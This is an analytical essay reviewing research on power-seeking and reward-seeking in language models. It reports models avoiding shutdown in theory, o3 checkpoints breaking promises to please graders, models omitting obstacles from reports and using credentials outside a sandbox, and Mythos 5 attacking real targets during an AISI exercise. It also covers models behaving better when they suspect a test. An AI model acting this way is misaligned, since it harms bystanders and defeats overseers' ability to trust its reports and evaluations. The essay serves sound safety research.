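A language model starts reward training with knowledge that the game-playing agents lacked. Its pretraining text describes misers, failed conquests and companies that grew too fast, and to predict those stories well, it has to learn that greed can fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that a system trained on text about nearly all areas of human knowledge is unlikely to repeat the key-gathering agent's mistake. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests, its reply rejected the idea as counterproductive.

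That is a good reason not to apply results from maze agents directly to language models. But a model that can explain why hoarding fails can still learn to hoard if hoarding earns reward. The pretraining data for the models that Piche and colleagues trained presumably included a lot of writing about fairness, and in the prisoner's dilemma the models all began with higher average rewards than greedy players get. Training them for their own payoff still made them greedy. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict greedy people accurately, so the model learns greedy behavior as well as criticism of it.

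Safety training can add much stronger penalties. If training took away the full reward for improper acquisition in the 5% of tasks that are penalized, instead of 1% of it, the pressure against the tendency would rise from 0.0005 to 0.05. The time to halve the tendency in those tasks would fall from 5.4 million units to under 2,000. Coverage would still be a problem, because much of the misbehavior in agentic tasks, where a model can actually acquire resources, remained after Anthropic's safety training in chat.

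### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, argue mathematically that training leaves convergent drives in place. Their argument is about avoiding shutdown, but the reasoning is similar for resources. They represent a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state of the environment. The training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the trained agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the original CoinRun training, for example, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level.

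The rewards that a goal assigns to unvisited states don't affect the rewards the agent received in training, so Krakovna and Kramar treat any rearrangement of them as giving another goal in the set. This also seems to require that the agent couldn't have reached those states during training, because otherwise a large enough reward on one of them would have made it worth visiting.

In the proof, the agent faces a new situation from which it can't return to any training state. One action shuts the agent down, and it receives the shutdown state's reward once. The other actions keep it running.

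Suppose a goal assigns a reward of 10 to shutdown and 0.05 per step to a room where the agent could stay forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the agent prefers to shut down. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 0.05 and staying worth 1,000, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals fit the training data equally well, since neither state appeared in training.

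The same swap works for any state that the agent can reach and keep returning to, if the discounted visits add up to more than one. With $n$ such states, every goal that favors shutdown has $n$ different counterparts that favor avoiding it, so at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. For nine states, that is at least nine tenths.

The counting step comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022). They found that many ways of making decisions, including some far from optimal, tend to seek power because changing the goal can easily redirect them toward it.

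The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. Suppose instead that shutdown gives a one-time reward of −1 and the room gives −0.5 per visit. Staying gives −50 in total, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying gives −100 and shutdown gives −0.5, so the agent still shuts down. A penalty on time or tokens can therefore make shutdown attractive as well as discourage acquisition.

The more serious difficulty is the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the set. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with cheese near one corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agents still searched near that corner. A random draw would almost never produce this habit, because nearly all goals in the set would have sent the agents to places unrelated to the cheese or the corner. Trained networks seem to learn goals connected to whatever accompanied reward during training.

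Krakovna accepts that the set of possible goals doesn't predict in general how a network will behave in new situations, but argues that power-seeking may still be predictable because goals connected to past rewards would often benefit from power too. That may well be true, but the prediction then depends on what networks actually learn, and counting possible goals adds little to it.

Thorstad challenges the use of state counts to predict behavior, using a thought experiment about an earlier theorem in the same line of work. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave. There it does harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either designers can solve the problem by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that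 Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to behavior. The same change would undermine Krakovna and Kramar's proof, which requires shutdown to be a single state that the agent visits once.

Thorstad (2024), *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that power-seeking theorems assume little about designers, who choose rewards and training tasks with some judgment. It also objects that a proof that agents avoid shutdown does not show that they pursue power. Part of this criticism does not apply to the argument about learned habits, because that argument starts from what training rewards. But it still depends on which tasks designers choose.

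### How much convergence predicts

Tarsney sets training aside and asks what follows if an observer knows nothing about an agent's goals. Tarsney measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does plus more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it, and may give something up or take a risk to reach it. Money, energy and computing power could increase an agent's power in this sense to the extent that they help with any goal, though Tarsney concedes that this picture is quite idealized.

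Most real choices require giving something up, and in those cases power often can't be used to rank the options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, with the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest prefers the first option because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that cares only about achieving one outcome prefers the second because it gives that outcome a probability of one half instead of one third. No measure of power can predict both choices without information about the agents' goals.

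Acquiring resources usually involves a trade-off, since it takes time or money the agent could use for something else. The thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of convergence often treat as one: that resources would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that many agents would pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank for it even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the law matter too.

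A learned habit can connect the first two claims, but the third needs a separate argument. An agent that gathers surplus keys or rents twice the computing power it needs is misgeneralizing, but it isn't close to disempowering anyone.

### Tests on language models

If reward training strengthened convergent drives in general, a model should show more of them as training proceeds. Alparslan and colleagues tested this on saved copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think from different points in its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios about behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed the behavior.

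The rate was 25.0% after the model had learned from example answers and 38.2% after it had learned from comparisons between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the rate peaked at 46.1% after 200 steps, then fell to 22.4% by step 800 and 11.8% in the final model. Before these last two stages, the model showed the behavior in 19 scenarios. The final model no longer showed it in 13 of them, but did show it in three scenarios where it hadn't before. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same two stages.

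This is evidence against the simple version of the argument, that any reward training strengthens convergent drives. It still fits the first premise, because mathematics and coding tasks reward acquisition so little. It is more surprising that the same model showed the behavior less often after further training, since correctly answering a mathematics problem has no obvious connection with resisting shutdown. If no part of the training penalized the behavior, the strict claim that a tendency narrows only where training penalizes it fails here. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may concentrate a model's probability on a narrower range of answers, making plans that were already unlikely even rarer.

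The measured drop could have other explanations. The researchers limited answers to 1,024 tokens, so a model that learned to reason at greater length might run out of space before it stated a plan. The average score fell by only about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the share of answers above the threshold fell by half. Ratings from a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched GPT-4o's on 69% of answers on average and on only 55% at the peak. None of the benchmark's six categories is about gathering money or computing power, so a lower score is weak evidence about resource acquisition in particular.

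Some of the scenarios also invite the behavior. In one, an AI system is organizing a climate conference that skeptics might disrupt, and the prompt asks for its plans, including steps that people might not immediately notice. A model that describes covert steps in reply may just be following instructions. Acquisition may therefore remain a skill that models use on request without becoming a habit.

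Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, measured how strongly requests affect the results. The same benchmark scenarios ended with a short text that either encouraged the model to keep control of what it needed for the task or required it to be open and obey human overrides. The table shows how often Qwen3 models then proposed or endorsed instrumental behavior. "Base" models have had only pretraining, and "thinking" models have had further training for long reasoning.

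| Model | With encouragement | With the opposite instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B, thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B, thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

A sentence or two of instruction moved the larger instruction-tuned model from one extreme almost to the other. The base models' answers changed less, probably because these models follow instructions less reliably in general. The larger instruction-tuned model's low rate under the restrictive text came partly from refusals, which made up 19.7% of its answers. Small differences in the table mean little, since 2.8% and 4.2% correspond to two and three answers out of 71.

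These results are consistent with a skill that the model uses only on request, but they can't establish that. Both texts told the model what to do, so the comparison doesn't show what it does when nobody mentions resources or overrides. An agent might gather too many resources by habit and still stop whenever someone tells it to.

Whether a skill becomes a habit may depend on how the training tasks present it. If every task that rewards resource acquisition also asks for it, the model might learn to acquire resources only when asked. The linear models predict that if even a small share of tasks reward unrequested acquisition, the tendency would eventually become broad again. A useful test therefore has to distinguish requested from unrequested acquisition. *SysAdmin* (2026) does this for agents that carry out computer commands, using a separate judge for resource acquisition that is given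 the agent's instructions and every command it ran. For example, installing monitoring tools is part of the agent's job if its instructions require them, but an agent that installs them unprompted may be seeking power. The language models used as judges still tended to flag too much, so the researchers corrected for this with human annotations.

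## What frontier models do

A developer who worries about resource acquisition can at least add training tasks that penalize it. Reward-seeking is harder to correct because it earns reward wherever there is a grader, the process that scores a model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behavior on what it believes the grader rewards. Every reinforcement learning task has some source of reward, so frontier models, the most capable ones, have had a lot of practice predicting what a grader will reward.

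### A tendency with no failing context

Højmark and colleagues point out that adding distinguishing levels may not work against reward-seeking. Moving the cheese penalizes a mouse that always heads for the corner, but not a policy that works out what each level rewards.

Such a policy loses reward when it misjudges the grader, but further training may only make it better at judging the grader. A developer who penalizes a lie may likewise teach the model only that graders check for lies in that kind of task. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

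Reward-seeking is different from cheating. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the study, describes in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* a model that sees how to make a coding test pass without solving the problem, reasons that graders would probably catch this, and solves it properly. It behaves as intended, but for the wrong reason. The reverse also happens when a game-playing boat spins in circles for points, exploiting its reward without any concept of a grader. Counting cheats therefore can't measure reward-seeking. A researcher has to change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behavior changes to match.

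### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that treated a grader's preference as a fact, because a model that read the preference in its prompt might recognize it as a test or not believe it. They trained two copies of each model, so that one might learn that the grader favors single quotation marks in code while users favor double ones, and the other would learn the reverse. Each copy had to learn opposing preferences for the grader and users because models that learned only one party's preference tended to infer that the other parties shared it.

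Let $f_1$ be the share of answers with some feature when the model believes that the grader wants the feature and another authority wants the opposite, and let $f_2$ be the share when it believes the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference in log-odds,

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{f_1}{1-f_1} - \ln\frac{f_2}{1-f_2}.$$

A positive value means the model sided with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move, even when the grader strongly influences the model.

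To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one that tried to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the right authority, but the user-pleasing version seemed to side slightly with the grader on three of the four evaluations. They attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. Whatever the cause, a change in the measure during training is easier to interpret than a single small value.

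They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint and tested them on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the preference for the grader over every other authority grew during the run. Preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the growth doesn't just reflect a stronger response to documents in general. The growth was clear in two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed in the other two.

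Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the formula above applied to the rates in the last column.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
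|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the late checkpoint's odds of breaking a promise by nearly 70, compared with about 2 for the early checkpoint. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model had an incentive to falsify reports.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. It mostly stopped when it came to believe that the grader valued honesty. This is worrying because a developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest.

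Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed only part of the problem. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the same run mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning a grader.

Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition framework predicts that varied training favors strategies that work across environments, and the growth during training fits that prediction. But the growth comes from one run, with no parallel run on less varied tasks, so it can't show which part of the training was responsible. The run also included no safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that people used.

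In a cleaner comparison from the same study, Højmark and colleagues compared models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests with the unmodified originals. Each model chose between two coding styles. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. Rewarding one narrow form of misbehavior strengthened a more general tendency in both models, but much more in gpt-oss-120b.

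### An open model without the effect

In December 2026, vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 as a course project. Ai2's *Olmo 3* presents this model family together with its training data and intermediate stages, so outsiders can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. vigji made this comparison and did not find the effect.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could matter. OpenAI's run was probably much longer and covered more kinds of task. The early o3 checkpoint showed only a small gap in the honesty experiment, and a shorter run might end at about that stage. A model also has to have learned something about graders before it can tailor its output to please them, and o3 may have learned more.

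Another possibility is that Olmo didn't use what it had read. Højmark and colleagues found that their models often failed to recall the documents in some environments, and a model that doesn't recall a grader's preference can't act on it. The difference in fine-tuning method is a less likely explanation. The o3 experiments changed all the weights, whereas vigji published adapters, the small add-ons that low-rank fine-tuning produces. But Højmark and colleagues also used adapters on gpt-oss-120b and found large effects.

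The result from Olmo rules out the simplest reading of the o3 study, that any reinforcement learning with a grader produces measurable reward-seeking. It also agrees with Alparslan and colleagues' finding that instrumental behavior became less common over the same stage of training in the same model family. Because vigji published the code, the documents and every output, other researchers can check whether Olmo lacked the tendency or the test failed to detect it.

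### Access beyond the task

Developers also measure what models do, whatever the reason, and one common test counts how often a model takes access or resources that its task didn't give it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for how often models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), which Anthropic had deliberately weakened for the test. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards it adds in normal use and measured how often they went beyond their intended limits when a task was hard or impossible.

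| Test | Model | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outside credentials or files (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Exceeding intended limits (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The two companies' rates aren't comparable because the scenarios differ, but the drop within each company is large. Anthropic's drop also affects more people than those who can use the restricted Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse.

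Newer models haven't always behaved better. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in agentic coding. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

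The two changes could be connected. A model that stops getting around obstacles improperly more often ends up with unfinished work. If a grader checks only how complete the work looks, leaving the obstacle out of the report may be the next most rewarding option. This is speculation, but it illustrates why a drop in one behavior doesn't show that the tendency behind it has weakened. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, so at least part of this improvement came from the context rather than the weights.

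Incidents are far rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic found them in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 completions it monitored, and they served the user's task rather than an independent goal of the model. An outside tester also saw the model read files beyond its environment, which Anthropic rated low severity.

A rate per completion can't be compared directly with a rate per test scenario, because most requests give a model no reason to look for extra access. If one completion in a thousand offered an opportunity to gain it, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that the model took one opportunity in ten. The rate per completion also leaves out any cases that monitoring missed.

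### When the people were real

The tendency has had effects outside a sealed test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in a simulated network but left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions that went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI found no real-world harm.

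Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The incident is better evidence of how the model decided whom its task allowed it to target. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

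The claim about penalties would predict this if the model's training exercises contained only simulated targets. Attacking whatever blocked the model's goal would then have earned reward, and no exercise would have lowered its score for harming a bystander. The model could evidently tell the two situations apart when asked, but nothing in such training would have taught it to act on the difference. Only Anthropic could say whether Mythos 5 was trained this way.

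### Why the newer models did better

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree on whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Even "improved training" is too vague to support the claim about penalties. It could mean that Anthropic penalized the use of outside access, removed tasks that had rewarded it, or trained the model on more examples of good behavior. OpenAI presents the 0% for GPT-6 Astra as a check on its view that the model understands users' intentions and appropriate behavior much better, but this explanation also leaves open what in training produced the change. The published rates therefore show that the tendency shrank, but not that a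 penalty was the cause.

The other explanation, awareness of being evaluated, has become harder to dismiss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A low rate in such tests may mean that training removed the tendency, or that it narrowed the tendency to situations that don't look like tests. In the second case, the features that mark a situation as a test would work like the contextual cues that hid misalignment in fine-tuned language models.

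A model can consider that something might be a test without acting differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights a stricter measure in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity in audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

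These two measures have very different implications for the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, and misbehaves 39% of the time otherwise. If it recognized 92% of the tests, it would misbehave in 3.1% of them. With 96% recognition, awareness alone could explain the whole drop.

Under the stricter measure, awareness would explain much less of the drop. If awareness shaped choices in 35% of tests for Mythos 5, as it did for Mythos 5.1, and in 43% for Mythos 5.2, the increase would have lowered the rate only from 39% to 34%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop. Neither calculation is conclusive, because both use awareness figures from tests other than the sandbox test, where an obvious weakness might make suspicion more common.

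They also assume that awareness makes models behave better. Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI exercise suggests that it can also make them behave worse, since a model that thinks the people around it are simulated may see no reason to avoid harming them. Some of the 39% could therefore come from a belief that nothing real was at stake. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

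Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, given how poor Mythos 5's justifications were. Good behavior is not equally strong evidence of alignment, because a reward-seeking model would also behave well whenever it expected a grader to look for good behavior.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. Training that narrows a broad misaligned tendency leaves misalignment that is limited to certain contexts. For severe misalignment of this kind, the report argues instead that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

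### What a comparison of releases can establish

Mythos 5 used outside access in 39% of scenarios. That high rate alone shows that Anthropic's training up to then, including any penalties, had left the tendency in place under those conditions. A single real incident can show the same thing.

A low rate establishes less. It shows that the model usually avoids the behavior in scenarios like those tested, which is useful if people will use the model in similar situations. It can't show why the model avoids the behavior, because a developer may change the pretraining data, the reward tasks, the safety training and the model's size between two releases, and any of these could affect the rate. How much even a 0% rate establishes depends on the number of trials. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time will complete 100 trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

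Testing the claim about penalties would require two training runs that start from the same checkpoint and differ only in whether some tasks penalize unauthorized access. The developer would measure how often the tendency appears before and after each run, both in situations like the penalized tasks and in situations that resemble ordinary work. A drop only in the run with penalties, and only in situations like the penalized tasks, would support the claim. A similar drop in both runs would be evidence that the tendency can narrow without a penalty.

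The models' suspicion that they are being tested would still complicate the measurements. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their method could help, because it can also change beliefs that aren't about graders. A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on documents implying that scenarios of a certain kind are always tests, and another on documents implying that they are always real. If both copies then used the outside credentials at the same low rate, that rate would probably not depend on whether the model believed it was being tested.
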